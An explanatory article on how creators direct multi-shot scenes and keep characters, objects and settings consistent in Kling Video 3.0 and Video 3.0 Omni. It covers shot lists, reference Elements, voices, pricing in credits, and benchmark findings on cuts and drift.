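# Multi-shot storyboarding and subject consistency in Kling Video 3.0 and Video 3.0 Omni

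## What are Kling Video 3.0 and Video 3.0 Omni, and why are cuts hard for video models?

Kling Video 3.0 and Kling Video 3.0 Omni are AI models that generate short video clips with sound from written descriptions, images and other reference material. Kling AI, the video-generation business of the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, released both in February 2026. Each clip lasts 3 to 15 seconds and can contain several camera shots, so a single generation can be close to an edited scene. Many earlier video models, including Kling's own, usually produced one continuous shot.

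### Launch and access

Kling AI announced the models on X on 4 February 2026, in a post that ForkLog's *Sora rival masters complex video editing* reproduces. In a press release the next day, Kling AI (2026) opened them to subscribers on its top plan, Ultra, and promised public access "soon". The Decoder's *Chinese AI video model Kling 3.0 takes another step* reported that the YouTube channel Theoretically Media, which had early access, expected the other subscription levels to follow within a week. That estimate looks about right, since a company blog post of 11 February, Kling AI's *Everything You Need to Know About Kling VIDEO 3.0 Omni* (2026), invites readers to use the 3.0 models as "Pro, Premier, or Ultra members". This invitation is weaker evidence than a dated release notice, so the exact day of general access remains unclear. Kuaishou's *Results Announcement for the Year Ended December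 31, 2025* gives only the month of the launch.

According to Yang Chen's *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0* (2026), Kling raised $2.8 billion in its first independent funding round in July 2026 and now runs separately from Kuaishou, which still owns a majority. Kling 4.0, which has succeeded the 3.0 models, launched fully on 15 October 2026, according to DoNews' *Kling 4.0上线后可灵AI流水实现提升，用户规模与ARPPU同步增长*.

### What each model is for

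Video 3.0 succeeds Video 2.6, and Video 3.0 Omni succeeds Video O1, which Kuaishou launched in late 2025 to handle generation and editing in one system. Kuaishou's *Kling AI Launches 3.0 Model* (2026) lists Video 3.0 under "Cinematic-quality Video Production" and Omni under "Comprehensive Reference and Ultimate Consistency". Video 3.0 works mainly from text, such as a paragraph describing a chase through a garden, with or without a start frame, which is an image that becomes the first frame of the clip. Omni suits a creator who already has material that the clip must match, such as an advertiser with photographs of a particular lipstick. According to Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Omni Model User Guide* (2026), Omni accepts up to seven reference images, or one video of 3 to 10 seconds with up to four images. Saved characters, objects and places, which Kling calls Elements, count towards the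 same limits.

The two models overlap. Video 3.0 also accepts Elements alongside a start frame, and both models can produce several shots in one run. The press release listed shot-by-shot storyboarding, in which the user sets the length and framing of each shot, only under Omni. A day later, Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Model User Guide* (2026) described much the same control for Video 3.0. At launch, both models had the same basic price per second, unless the user gave Omni a video to work from. They are still separate models, so test results for one don't necessarily apply to the other. Research papers occasionally call Omni "Kling O3".

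### A conversation on a train

Kling's guide to Omni includes a ten-second dialogue between two passengers, Mike and Cindy, that illustrates most of the film terms needed to discuss this subject.

| Shot | Time | Framing | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 s | Both people in view | Mike and Cindy sit face to face on an old green train |
| 2 | 1–3 s | Close-up | Cindy, in profile, looks out of the window and asks where they are going |
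| 3 | 3–6 s | Close-up | Mike looks at her and describes a place where summer lasts all year |
| 4 | 6–8 s | Left open | Cindy turns to him, smiles and says that she loves summer |
| 5 | 8–10 s | Wide | The two smile at each other |

A shot is a stretch of video seen from one continuous camera view. The camera may move during a shot, even all the way around a person. The train scene has four hard cuts, where one shot changes to another instantly between two frames. An editor can instead use a gradual transition, such as a dissolve, fade or wipe, which spreads the change over several frames.

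Framing is how much of a scene the picture shows. A wide shot shows whole figures and their surroundings, a medium shot shows a person from roughly the waist up, and a close-up fills the picture with a face or an object. The middle of the train scene, from Cindy to Mike and back to Cindy, is a shot-reverse-shot, in which the camera shows one speaker, then the other from the opposite direction, then the first again. This familiar pattern works because viewers assume that the two people are still sitting opposite each other in the same carriage. That assumption fails if Cindy has different hair or a different window beside her when she returns at the sixth second.

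The Video 3.0 guide has a similar exchange on a villa terrace. The prompt specifies one close-up, of a man as he replies to a woman, and leaves most other camera choices to the model.

### From a prompt to a clip

Most current video generators are diffusion models. Developers train them by adding random noise to captioned clips and having a neural network estimate what each clip looked like before the noise. After millions of examples, the network can generate a clip starting from noise alone. To do this, the software converts the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning, fills a compressed representation of the whole clip with random values, and runs the network on it repeatedly. Each pass removes some of the noise and brings the clip closer to the prompt. Broad layout tends to appear early and fine detail late. A decoder then expands the result into video frames.

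Many of these models process all the frames together, so a shirt near the start of the clip can influence the same shirt near the end. But there is normally no set, no actor and no three-dimensional plan of the carriage that a camera could move around. Consistency comes from regularities the network learned from its training clips. The result also depends on the random starting noise, so the same prompt with different noise gives a different clip, often with a different-looking person.

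Cuts make this process harder in two ways. The first is timing. Within a single take, each frame looks very much like the one before it, and this is among the strongest regularities in any collection of video. A hard cut breaks this pattern completely, and the pattern then has to resume until the next cut. For the train scene, the model has to produce an abrupt change at one, three, six and eight seconds and nowhere else.

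Cutting between shots seems to be harder when the location stays the same, at least for weaker systems. *MSBench* (Huang, Liang et al., 2026) tested 14 video generators on scripts that specify the timing, camera view and content of each shot. Six systems produced between 13 and 47 percentage points fewer of the requested cuts when consecutive shots stayed in the same place than when the place changed. The gaps were largest for four older general-purpose models, including Kling's Video 2.6. The researchers then rewrote 24 scripts so that the second shot moved to a new location, and ran both versions on Video 2.6 and two Wan models. The move added a shot change in 32 of the paired comparisons and removed one in only 3, although most of the added changes were not the hard cut that the script requested. For these systems, a new location works as a cue to change the shot. Video 3.0 was among the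 eight systems with no significant gap, which suggests that models can learn to cut within a single location.

The other difficulty is that the shot after a cut can show things that were not visible before. If the train scene opens with Mike from the side, his close-up needs the front of his face, the seat behind his head and perhaps part of the carriage wall that was out of view. The model can generate any plausible version of each, but that version has to match what the audience has already seen and stay the same through the wide shot at the end. A moving camera reveals new surfaces gradually, with plenty of overlap between frames to guide the picture, but the shots on either side of a cut may overlap very little.

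An unintended change in how a person, object or setting looks is usually called drift. A new camera angle alone doesn't count as drift. When Huang and colleagues used an AI judge to score recurring people and objects, they instructed it to ignore changes that the viewpoint, pose or script could explain.

A video model can time its cuts well without keeping the scene's appearance consistent across them. MultiShotMaster, a research system that takes the length of each shot as an input, produced shots that could be compared in 99.4% of the relevant scripts, but scored 73.3 out of 100 for background consistency. Google's Veo 3.1 produced shots that could be compared in only 82.6% of the scripts, but scored 88.7 on those.

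### Why older models returned a single take

The older models in the same test often produced a single shot when the script called for several. The four general-purpose models delivered the requested number of shots in 32.3% of videos when the script had two shots, and in 5.0% when it had four. Only two of the four could be tested on 15-second scripts, and between 60% and 73% of those videos were a single take.

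Huang and colleagues trace this to the training data. Developers commonly run a shot-boundary detector over their raw footage and split it at each detected cut, so that each training clip contains one shot. The developers of HunyuanVideo-1.5, one of the four models, also discarded clips that still contained a transition. A conversation in a film therefore becomes separate clips of each speaker, each with its own caption and nothing linking it to the others. As a result, the network has seen almost nothing that corresponds to a phrase such as "cut to" in a prompt.

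Developers split training videos at cuts partly because scene changes and fades confuse text-to-video models and make training much less efficient, according to *VidGen-1M* (2024). That paper describes a training collection built by dividing 3.8 million long videos into 108 million clips. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) adds that its developers wanted the model to learn changes that are "physically plausible instead of artificially edited". A cut can replace a woman by a window with a man in a single frame, and a model meant to predict the real world should not learn that people change this way. Splitting also continues in work that does not aim to generate several shots. *Conditional Residual Prediction* (October 2026) reports experiments on about 15 million clips, each five or six seconds long and cut from a single shot.

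The explanation is persuasive, but it rests on a match between training practice and behaviour. The MSBench study did not retrain a model with the cuts left in. The pipelines the study cites also belong to openly documented models such as HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX, so applying the explanation to Video 2.6 assumes that it was trained similarly. Even Video 2.6 did not always produce a single take, and made about a third of the shot changes that the scripts requested.

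### Joining separate clips

Creators who wanted a scene with cuts worked around the problem by generating each shot as a separate clip and joining the clips in editing software. The train scene would take five runs of the model, five prompts that each describe the carriage again, and trimming by hand. Researchers automated this process. In some systems, a language model writes a prompt for each shot and the software joins the resulting clips. In others, an image generator makes a still picture for each shot and a video model then animates the stills, in the hope that matching pictures will keep the characters recognisable.

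This gives the creator complete control over timing, because the cut falls wherever the editor puts it, but it makes appearance hard to keep consistent. Each run starts from new noise, and without a reference, only the prompt links it to the previous one. "A young woman by the window of an old green train" fits thousands of faces and many different carriages. A longer description rules some of them out but still leaves room for variation. A start frame helps with whatever it shows, but a picture of Cindy doesn't show the wall behind the camera, which Mike's close-up needs. Using the last frame of one clip to start the next carries over the details, but also the camera position, so it extends the shot when the scene calls for a cut.

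VideoGen-of-Thought, an automated system of this type, can produce attractive individual shots that match poorly. In the MSBench test, its shots had the second-highest aesthetic score of all 14 systems. But it scored only 47.4 out of 100 for keeping people and objects the same between shots and 41.6 for backgrounds, while every other system scored at least 81.9 and 73.3 respectively. Huang and colleagues attribute these low scores to its generating the shots independently. A patient human editor would probably do better by replacing mismatched takes, but each new attempt takes time and uses credits.

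Kling sold the 3.0 models partly as a way to avoid this work. Kling AI wrote that stitching short clips together "often results in visual jumps or inconsistencies", and its launch announcement promised an end to "tedious cutting and editing". These are a seller's claims, and they can apply only within the 15 seconds of a single run. A longer scene still has to be assembled from several clips, and Cindy has to stay consistent across them.

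## How does a creator direct a scene across several cuts?

A creator who wants cuts turns on Kling's Multi-Shot switch and picks one of two modes. In automatic Multi-Shot, the creator describes the scene and the model divides it into shots. In Custom Multi-Shot, the creator writes a shot list that gives the length and content of each shot. In both modes, the creator chooses a total length between 3 and 15 seconds, and the model returns a single clip that includes the cuts. According to Kling AI, Video 3.0 produces a single shot by default when the switch is off.

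### Letting the model choose the shots

In automatic mode, a creator provides only a prompt and a clip length. For example, they might describe a woman asking a question over breakfast, a man answering and the woman laughing, and set the length to ten seconds. The model determines the number of shots, the length of each and the camera positions.

According to Kling AI's *Kling 3.0 15s Video* (2026), the model chooses camera angles based on the nouns and verbs in the prompt, so a line of dialogue might get a close-up and an action a wide shot. A calm description can produce fewer, longer shots, and a busy one more frequent cuts. Kling AI gives no figures to support this, but if it is right, a creator who gets too many cuts could try describing fewer events.

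The creator can still make a few choices in the prompt, such as the single close-up in Kling's villa-terrace scene. But turning on the switch doesn't guarantee a cut. Kling AI warns that the model "will flexibly adjust" if a scene seems better suited to one shot.

### Dictating the shots

Custom Multi-Shot lets the creator set a description and length for each shot. Adobe offers both 3.0 models in Firefly, its AI image and video service, and Adobe's *Generate videos using Kling* explains the controls there. The creator selects "Add shot", writes a prompt for the new shot and moves a slider to set its length. An "Auto" control lets the model choose the number and lengths of the shots instead.

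| | Multi-Shot off | Automatic | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the clip | Creator | Creator | Creator |
| Number of shots | One | Model, up to six | Creator, up to six |
| Length of each shot | Same as the clip | Model | Creator |
| Framing and camera movement | Prompt, with the model filling gaps | Prompt, with the model filling gaps | Shot descriptions, with the model filling gaps |

The shot lengths in a custom list have to add up to the length of the clip. Kling AI's example is a 15-second video with shots of three, four, five and three seconds.

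Developers can also send a shot list from their own software through an API. Alibaba Cloud's *Kling* documents one such API for customers in its Beijing region. For each shot, the developer supplies its position in the sequence, its length and a piece of text. The length is set as a number, but the model has to interpret the framing, camera angle, movement, action and dialogue from the text. Kling AI promises that the model will "strictly follow" a custom shot list, a claim that can be checked with Huang and colleagues' MSBench test.

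In custom mode, the software ignores the general prompt and uses only the shot descriptions, so the train carriage has to appear in those descriptions or in a picture. Each description can hold 512 characters, around 80 or 90 English words. The software cuts off anything beyond that without reporting an error, so a line of dialogue at the end of a long description could disappear. Automatic mode allows 2,500 characters in its single prompt and reports an error above that. Chinese characters and English letters count the same, so a description in Chinese can carry far more detail.

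Writing shots separately also makes it easy to contradict oneself. One of Kling's own six-shot prompts has a rider travelling through snow on a motorcycle in the second and fourth shots and on a snowmobile in the sixth. The picture supplied with that prompt may show which vehicle is meant, but a text-only prompt would leave the choice to the model.

### Limits on length and number of shots

Both modes allow up to six shots, according to Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Multi-Shot* (2026), and Alibaba Cloud's interface accepts one to six in a custom list. Kling AI wrote in February that Omni supports "up to six camera cuts", but it probably meant shots, since six cuts would produce seven shots. According to Adobe's help page, a user can "add up to 5 shots", which could mean five in total or five after the one already on the screen, so five is the safer number to plan for in Firefly.

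Alibaba Cloud accepts shot lengths only in whole seconds, with a minimum of one second, so a three-second clip can hold at most three shots. Six shots in a 15-second clip last two and a half seconds on average. Whole-second cuts are too coarse for a music video. At 100 beats a minute, the beats are 0.6 seconds apart, so a cut can land on a beat only once every three seconds. An editor would have to trim the shots afterwards to match the other beats.

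Omni has tighter limits when the creator supplies a video. A new clip made with a reference video can last 3 to 10 seconds, and an edited video keeps its original length. The interface can't generate new sound in either case.

A custom list can also contain a single shot. Kling AI uses a one-shot list for a 15-second scene in which the camera circles a couple on a mountain in Iceland. Prompts for long takes can also specify when events happen. In Kling's uncut garden chase, people in ball gowns run into the picture at the fourth second and the camera begins to move closer at the eighth.

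### Writing a shot list

A complete entry in a shot list states how long the shot lasts, how much the picture shows, what happens, what anyone says and how the camera moves. Kling's guide to Omni uses two formats for these lists. Here is the third shot of its train conversation, reworded, in both formats.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Numbered, with a duration | Shot 3 (3s): Cut to a close-up of Mike. He watches Cindy and tells her about a country of endless summer. |
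| Time-stamped | 00:03–00:06, close-up: Mike watches Cindy and tells her about a country of endless summer. Audio: wheels on the rails, a low hum in the carriage. |

The numbered form is easier to revise. If the creator gives Cindy an extra second in shot 2, only that shot's length and the total change, while in the time-stamped form every later time has to change too. Time stamps make it easier to see what should be happening at a given moment, which helps with sound. The guide's time-stamped example, a locker-room scene, includes an audio note for most of its shots and continues the crackle of a cigarette from one shot to the next.

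Kling 3.0 Turbo, a faster and cheaper model, uses a stricter version of the numbered form. Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to the model, dates it to 17 June 2026. *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Turbo*, a guide from Runware, which also sells access, describes putting the whole list of shots into one prompt. Each entry contains the word "shot", the shot's number, its length in seconds and a description, and semicolons separate the entries.

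Kling AI advises creators to settle the place, characters and visual style before dividing the scene into shots, and to show something new in each shot. A second view of the same action takes up time but adds no information. The company also advises naming the speaker of each line, especially when several people are present.

### The train scene, shot by shot

The four cuts between Mike and Cindy follow the attention of someone watching their conversation.

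The opening shot has one second to establish where the two are sitting. The scene then cuts to Cindy, whose question gives the audience a reason to want to see Mike, and at the third second it cuts to him. His gaze shows viewers where Cindy is, now that she is out of frame. At the sixth second the scene returns to her. Viewers last saw her facing the window, so the prompt has her turn towards him before she answers. The last cut, at the eighth second, moves back to show them both smiling. It ends the exchange and puts the two close-ups back into one space, where viewers would easily notice any mismatch between them.

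Even this careful list leaves many details to the model. It doesn't specify camera movement for any shot or framing for the fourth. It also omits what is outside the window, what the two characters are wearing and the time of day. The guide supplies some of these details with a picture and Elements for Mike and Cindy.

### How much speech fits in a shot

A shot has to be long enough for its dialogue, and conversational English runs at roughly two and a half words a second. The train scene's 24 words seem to fit its ten seconds overall, but they are spread unevenly across the shots.

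| Shot | Length | Words | Words per second | Time at an ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Cindy) | 2 s | 6 | 3 | 2.4 s |
| 3 (Mike) | 3 s | 15 | 5 | 6 s |
| 4 (Cindy) | 2 s | 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 s |

To finish his line before the cut, Mike would have to talk at about twice the ordinary speed. Otherwise the line runs into the next shot, where Cindy has to turn, smile, nod and reply within two seconds.

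A creator could solve this by giving Mike six seconds and Cindy's question three, but the scene would then last 14 seconds and cost 40% more. Shortening the line to "Somewhere it's summer all year" is cheaper, because those five words fit into two seconds. The line could also continue over a shot of Cindy listening, as film editors often do.

The locker-room scene uses this last method. In a ten-second clip, a man named Goro delivers a 28-word speech, and one of the shots shows a young woman listening to him. The prompt puts the whole speech in the final two-second block, which is too short for it. The speech would fit well if it ran through the entire clip, at 2.8 words a second. But the fourth shot, which starts at the sixth second, shows his mouth forming "pop", the fourth word of the speech. If he says it there, he has less than four seconds for the remaining 24 words. A creator copying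 this format would do better to divide the speech between the shots.

Action and dialogue have to fit into the same time. In Alibaba Cloud's sample request, a character has five seconds to squat down, dig up an iron box, find a key and a cassette inside it, and play the tape. His father's voice then speaks a 15-word sentence within the same five seconds, though the sentence alone would take six.

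### What a start frame fixes

A start frame sets how the clip begins. In *Generate Multi-Shot Videos with Kling 3.0 Standard Video in Kaiber Canvas*, a help page for another video tool that offers the model, Phil describes the start frame as an anchor for the opening shot. The model keeps the look, layout and details of the picture and adds motion. In Alibaba Cloud's interface, the picture also sets the video's proportions, so a vertical start frame produces a vertical clip and the creator doesn't choose the proportions separately.

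The first shot in the list therefore has to describe the start frame. For the train scene, the start frame should show Mike and Cindy together from the side. A portrait of Cindy would conflict with the first shot, and the model would have to move the camera or add a cut to bring Mike into view.

The later shots are much less predictable, because the model has to generate whatever the start frame doesn't show. A side view of Mike gives it little more than colours, clothes and materials to use in his close-up. The start frame also doesn't affect when the cuts come. Both models also accept an end frame, which sets how the clip finishes but doesn't determine what happens in the middle. To specify how a person looks from several sides, a creator needs an Element.

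Kling's own site can generate video from text alone, and Phil calls the start frame optional, but Adobe says Kling models in Firefly require one.

### What a scene costs

Kling charges by the second, in credits that come with a subscription. At launch, both models cost 12 credits a second at 1080p with sound, so the ten-second train scene would have cost 120 credits. The launch price lists have no extra charge for cuts.

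| Setting | Credits per second | Train scene, 10 s | Longest clip, 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720p, silent | 6 | 60 | 90 |
| 720p, with sound | 9 | 90 | 135 |
| 1080p, silent | 8 | 80 | 120 |
| 1080p, with sound | 12 | 120 | 180 |
| 4K | 30 | 300 | 450 |

Kling AI (2026) added the 4K setting to the 3.0 models on 23 April, after the other settings. Kling AI's *Kling 3.0 Credit Cost* (2026), published in July, gives the 4K price but doesn't repeat the launch rates for 720p and 1080p, which may still apply. It tells users to check the current price on the screen before they generate. On Video 3.0, giving a character a chosen voice adds 2 credits a second.

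On the July page, the Standard plan renews at $8.80 a month for 660 credits, enough for five versions of the train scene at about $1.60 each. The Ultra plan costs $159.99 for 26,000 credits, which lowers the price of the scene to about 74 cents. Kling AI also advertises the Standard plan as enough for 33 videos at 720p, which works out to 20 credits each, but a silent five-second clip from the 3.0 models uses 30.

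Other companies sell the models for cash. fal's *How to Use Kling 3.0 Pro in 2026 Like a Pro*, last updated in June, puts the price at 16.8 cents a second with sound and 11.2 cents without, or $1.68 for the train scene with its dialogue. Sound raises the price by half, as it does in Kling's launch rates for 1080p. Prices vary a good deal between sellers. Krea's *Kling 3.0 API Access* reports a price of about 88 cents for five seconds in standard mode, more per second than fal charges for Pro with sound.

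### Retries and what users report

A scene often costs more than the price of one run because the first result needs another attempt. Kling AI advises creators to keep credits in reserve for testing prompts, reordering shots and checking consistency.

Several of the named people who describe working with the 3.0 models have a tie to Kling. Kling credits Nigel Watson, who wrote the locker-room prompt, and Dave Clark, who made a four-shot scene in a truck, as "Creative Partners". Dustin Callif, president of the production company Tool, praised the "precise creative control" of 4K output in a promotional article on Kling's site. None of these examples includes a count of failed attempts. Krea's staff ran the model and measured prices and generation times, but Krea sells access to it.

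In *可灵4.0深夜上线，支持30秒一镜到底，熟悉的可灵回来了*, 数字生命卡兹克 (2026) describes spending tens of thousands of credits on Kling 4.0 in one night. The reviewer liked many of the results but said randomness will always be a problem with AI video, however strong the models become, and recommends drafting on the cheaper 4.0 Flash before paying for the full model. The review did not test 3.0, but nothing about the older models suggests that they are less random.

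Kling AI gives similar advice for the 3.0 models. It recommends making a draft at low resolution to check the flow and pacing, then generating the final version at 1080p or 4K. A 720p draft of the train scene with sound costs 90 credits, and the 1080p version costs 120. If the creator needs four attempts to get the prompt right, four drafts and a final version cost 480 credits, the same as four attempts at 1080p. Drafting is therefore cheaper only if the prompt takes at least five attempts, or at least two for a 4K scene. Silent drafts cost even less, but the creator can't use them to check whether Mike finishes his sentence.

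A good draft also doesn't guarantee a good final version, because the final run starts from new noise, which can change Cindy's face or move a cut. Firefly lets users enter a seed, a number that controls this randomness, but Adobe promises only "similar" clips from the same seed and settings. Enlarging the draft with separate software would preserve the timing, but Wonder Studios, another company in Kling's promotional article, complains that such software tends to alter the characters.

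Retries cost more in a scene with several shots, because one bad shot can spoil the whole clip. Suppose each shot in the train scene has a 90% chance of turning out well, regardless of the others. All five then succeed in 59% of runs, and a good clip costs about 203 credits on average. Making the shots separately would take five clips of three seconds, the shortest length available, at 36 credits each. With the same 90% chance, a full set of good shots would cost 200 credits on average. The real chances are unknown, and separate clips also have to match each other. Still, the example shows that a single run saves credits only if the model is fairly reliable.

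A creator with four good shots and one bad one can also edit the clip or replace only the bad shot. Adobe recommends trying an editing prompt before generating the clip again. In Omni, though, editing ten seconds of 1080p video costs 160 credits at launch rates, which is more than a new attempt. Editing can keep the original sound, which matters if the dialogue came out well. Replacing only the bad shot costs 36 credits and takes some manual editing, and the new shot has to match the ones around it.

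### When automatic mode is the better choice

Kling AI recommends automatic mode for "fast ideation" and custom mode for "professional production", but it is more useful to choose based on how much the creator already knows about the scene. A creator who has a conversation to film but no plan for the shots loses little by letting the model choose them, since standard alternating close-ups usually work. Automatic mode also saves the creator from working out how to fit lines into whole seconds, although the model may not do it any better.

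A custom shot list makes sense when a particular moment matters. An advertiser may need the product to fill the last three seconds, or a director may need a shot to end on a look that the next clip continues from. A custom list is also safer when a single take would be useless.

The two modes work well in sequence. A creator can run the scene once in automatic mode, note each shot and its length, and then write a custom list that keeps the good shots. For the train scene, a silent 720p trial would cost 60 credits.

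## How are characters, objects and places specified so that they stay the same?

Using the name Cindy throughout a shot list does not specify what she looks like. A creator can describe her in words, supply a picture, or save her as an Element, a named set of images or a short video that later prompts can reuse. For the train scene, Kling AI gave Omni a short video of Mike, another of Cindy, and one still picture.

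### What each kind of reference contributes

| Reference | What the creator supplies | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | Words in the prompt | The features it names | Everything else, including most of a face |
| Start frame | One image | The opening view | Anything hidden or too small to make out |
| Reference image | One image, with its purpose stated in the prompt | A subject, style or setting seen from one side | The other sides |
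| Element from images | Two to four images | One subject from several sides | Sides that no image shows, and how the subject moves |
| Element from a video | 3 to 8 seconds of one character | The character's appearance in motion, and usually a voice | Whatever the character never shows the camera |

The model takes only some feature from a reference image, such as a person, a style or a room, so the image itself may never appear in the clip, unlike a start frame. Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Omni Reference Workflows for Multi-Element Video* (2026) therefore advises creators to state which feature the image should guide. In Kling's lipstick advertisement, a stream of colour spreads into a pattern taken from a reference image. The lipstick itself is an Element with four pictures, because viewers have to recognise it.

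An Element helps most when the camera reaches a side of the subject that the start frame doesn't show. Kling AI's *Kling Element Library User Guide* (2026) illustrates this with two clips in which the camera circles round to a girl's face, and she looks up and smiles. One clip was made from only the start frame, so the model had to make up whatever that frame hid. The other also used an Element with three pictures of her. A made-up face can look natural but still be a different person's. This is a single example chosen by the seller, but the reasoning applies to any video model.

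### Making an Element

To make an Element from images, a creator uploads a main picture, preferably from the front, and one to three more that show other angles or details. The software identifies the type of subject, and the creator corrects the type if necessary and adds a name and description. Kling's types include characters, animals, props, costumes, scenes and special effects. Adobe Firefly offers only characters, items and locations, and also allows a maximum of four pictures.

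Someone with only one picture can have Kling's image model generate the missing views. Members get three free uses a day and pay 5 credits for each one after that, while making the Element itself is free. A generated view is a guess about the hidden side. This does no harm for an invented character, because later clips copy the guess, but it is riskier for a real product. If the generated view puts the wrong label on the back of a bottle, the Element can carry that mistake into every advertisement.

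An Element of a person also includes the clothes they are wearing in the pictures, which is convenient for a single scene but awkward for a story that covers several days. Kling's costume type lets a creator save an outfit separately and combine it with the person. Adobe's description box lets the creator list attributes that the model should ignore, such as a winter coat worn in the only good photograph. Adobe gives no figures for how often this works.

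For a video Element, the creator uploads a clip or records one in Kling's phone app, which gives instructions for capturing several angles. GMI Cloud, which sells access to Kling's models, requires a 1080p clip in widescreen or vertical format (*Kling Create Element*). Kling AI claims that this method gives its "strongest consistency level" and that the model picks up body movements as well as looks. Video plausibly works better than four stills, since a person turning their head shows many intermediate angles. But video Elements work only for characters, so a room or a lipstick still needs pictures.

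In Omni, typing "@" in the prompt brings up the saved Elements. Picking one from the list is safer than typing its name from memory. Kling's guide, for example, introduces an Element as "Asian Girl" but uses "Korean Girl" in the prompt.

### How many references each model accepts

| Input | Video 3.0 | Video 3.0 Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | Yes | Yes |
| Start frame, with or without an end frame | Yes | Yes |
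| Reference images that are not frames | Not listed | Yes |
| Elements | Up to three, alongside a start frame | Yes |
| A video to work from | Not listed | One, lasting 3 to 10 seconds |
| Images and Elements in total | No combined figure given | Seven, or four with a video |

In Omni, an Element appears to take up one of the seven places however many pictures it contains. A creator could therefore supply as many as 28 pictures as seven Elements, but only seven as separate reference images. Someone with three photographs of the same lipstick is better off combining them into one Element, which leaves six places free and makes clear that all three show the same object.

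A video Element doesn't seem to count as the video that lowers the limit to four. Omni can't generate sound when the creator supplies a video to work from, but the train scene uses two video Elements and has spoken dialogue.

Elements are more restricted in Video 3.0. They "must appear in the reference frames", according to the Q&A in Kling AI's guide, although the guide's earlier instructions only recommend this. If this is a requirement, a creator can't use an Element to introduce someone who first appears after a cut. Everyone whose appearance matters has to be in the start frame or an end frame.

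An end frame may not be available for a scene with cuts. Scenario, another service that offers the model, accepts end images only with single-scene prompts, according to Scenario's *Kling V3*. Kling AI lists start and end frames as compatible with multiple shots in Omni, so the restriction may be specific to Scenario or to Video 3.0. Scenario also returns an error if an Element has no image of its own apart from the start image.

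### Giving a character a voice

A character Element can also include a voice. If the Element is made from a video, the software extracts the voice from the clip, and the creator can keep or replace it. If it is made from images, the creator can upload a recording, pick a voice from Kling's library or leave the character without one. The prompt then only needs to specify the speaker, the line and the delivery. Kling AI advises against describing the voice again in the prompt, presumably because the description could conflict with the recording.

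Kling's guides give two minimum lengths for an uploaded recording. The main text of the Kling AI guide to Omni and a later Kling AI guide to lip-syncing give a minimum of 3 seconds, but the questions and answers at the end of the Omni guide and the guide to Elements give a range of 5 to 30 seconds. Five seconds is the safer minimum, because a recording of 5 to 30 seconds satisfies all of the guides. fal also requires that length to create a Kling voice through its interface.

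The 3-second figure may come from video Elements, which can be that short. According to GMI Cloud's rules, a human voice in such a clip triggers voice creation, with no separate minimum length for the speech. A 5- to 8-second clip in which the person talks throughout avoids the uncertainty.

The recording should have one speaker, little background noise, no music and a fairly neutral tone. Kling AI also recommends a moderate pace. If two characters talk to each other, they need different voices.

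### Two people in a living room

A scene in Kling's guide to Omni shows two characters in one room across three shots. In the first three-second shot, Grace is eating cookies on a sofa when Alan walks in with a Samoyed, which lunges for the cookie in her hand. In the next shot, which lasts two seconds, Alan sits beside her, pulls the dog back and makes a joke in close-up. The third shot is a three-second close-up of Grace answering.

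The prompt comes with four references, three fewer than the limit. Grace and Alan each have a video Element, the dog has an Element made from three pictures, and one image provides the background.

| Feature | What specifies it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Grace's and Alan's faces | Their videos | Any side they don't turn to the camera |
| Their voices | The sound in those videos, unless replaced | The delivery of each line |
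| Their clothes | Their videos | Anything outside the picture |
| The dog | Three pictures | How it looks in motion |
| The room | One image | The side behind the camera |
| The cookies and the leash | The prompt | Colour, shape and size |
| Seating | "Beside her" in the prompt | Whether Alan is on her left or right |

The references specify the room less fully than the people. The first shot can use much the same view as the image, but the close-ups may not. If the camera films Alan from Grace's side of the sofa, the background could include a wall or window that isn't in the image. The close-up of Grace could reveal another unseen part of the room. The model would have to invent both parts, with no reference to ensure that they fit together.

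Viewers might not notice in eight seconds, especially if the backgrounds are out of focus, but they would be more likely to if a later clip showed the whole wall by the door. A creator who expects to reuse the room can save it as a scene Element with up to four views, including one from the sofa towards the door. This Element would replace the single image without taking up another place.

Clothing that the reference video doesn't show causes a similar problem. If Grace's video shows only her head and shoulders, the model has to generate the rest of her outfit without a reference when she appears on the sofa. This hardly matters in this scene, because she ends in close-up, but the outfit could be different in another clip made with the same Element. A full-length view or a costume Element would prevent this. A phrase such as "grey jeans" might also work, but in a custom shot list the creator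 would have to repeat it in each shot where her legs are visible.

Video 3.0 could probably handle the scene only with a different opening. Grace, Alan and the dog would use all three Elements, and the start frame would provide the room. But Alan and the dog come in during the first shot, so a start frame showing Grace alone on the sofa would leave them out. The creator could start with Alan already standing in the doorway, but then the video wouldn't show him coming in.

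### Scenes longer than 15 seconds

If the conversation on the sofa lasts 40 seconds, the creator needs at least three clips. The simplest way to keep the clips consistent is to reuse the same Elements. Video 3.0, Omni, Video O1 and some of Kling's image models can all use the same library. The saved Elements give each run the same references for the room and the characters' faces and voices, but they don't record what happened in earlier clips. If Grace has eaten half a cookie and Alan is holding the leash in his left hand, the next prompt has to mention both.

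Starting a clip from the last frame of the previous one carries over such details without a description. This suits a shot that continues from one clip into the next. However, the last frame may leave out something important, such as Grace's appearance if the clip ends on a close-up of Alan. This method also carries over mistakes, so if Alan's nose has become slightly narrower by the end of the first clip, the second clip starts with the narrower nose.

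The two methods work well together. On Video 3.0, a creator can use the last frame as the start frame and also attach Alan's Element, which still shows his original face. *EntityBench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system called EntityMem that separates the two in a similar way. When a shot continues from the previous one, EntityMem uses the last frame as the new first frame but does not save it among the character references, so a flawed frame cannot replace a good portrait.

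Adobe recommends dividing the script into short clips, keeping the descriptions and Elements consistent, and combining the clips on an editing timeline. A planned cut is a good place to join two clips, because the new camera angle hides small differences in posture that would look like a jump in a continuous shot. A bound voice can carry over between clips, but each run generates its own background noise, which may change at the join. A continuous background track under all the clips can cover the change.

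### How errors build up over many shots

A chain of last frames becomes less reliable as it grows. Lai, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain in *GroundShot* that when each shot relies on the previous ones, an error in one becomes part of the reference for the next, which can add another error. They argue that viewers compare each later appearance of a person with the first clear one. On this view, every shot should refer to the same good picture.

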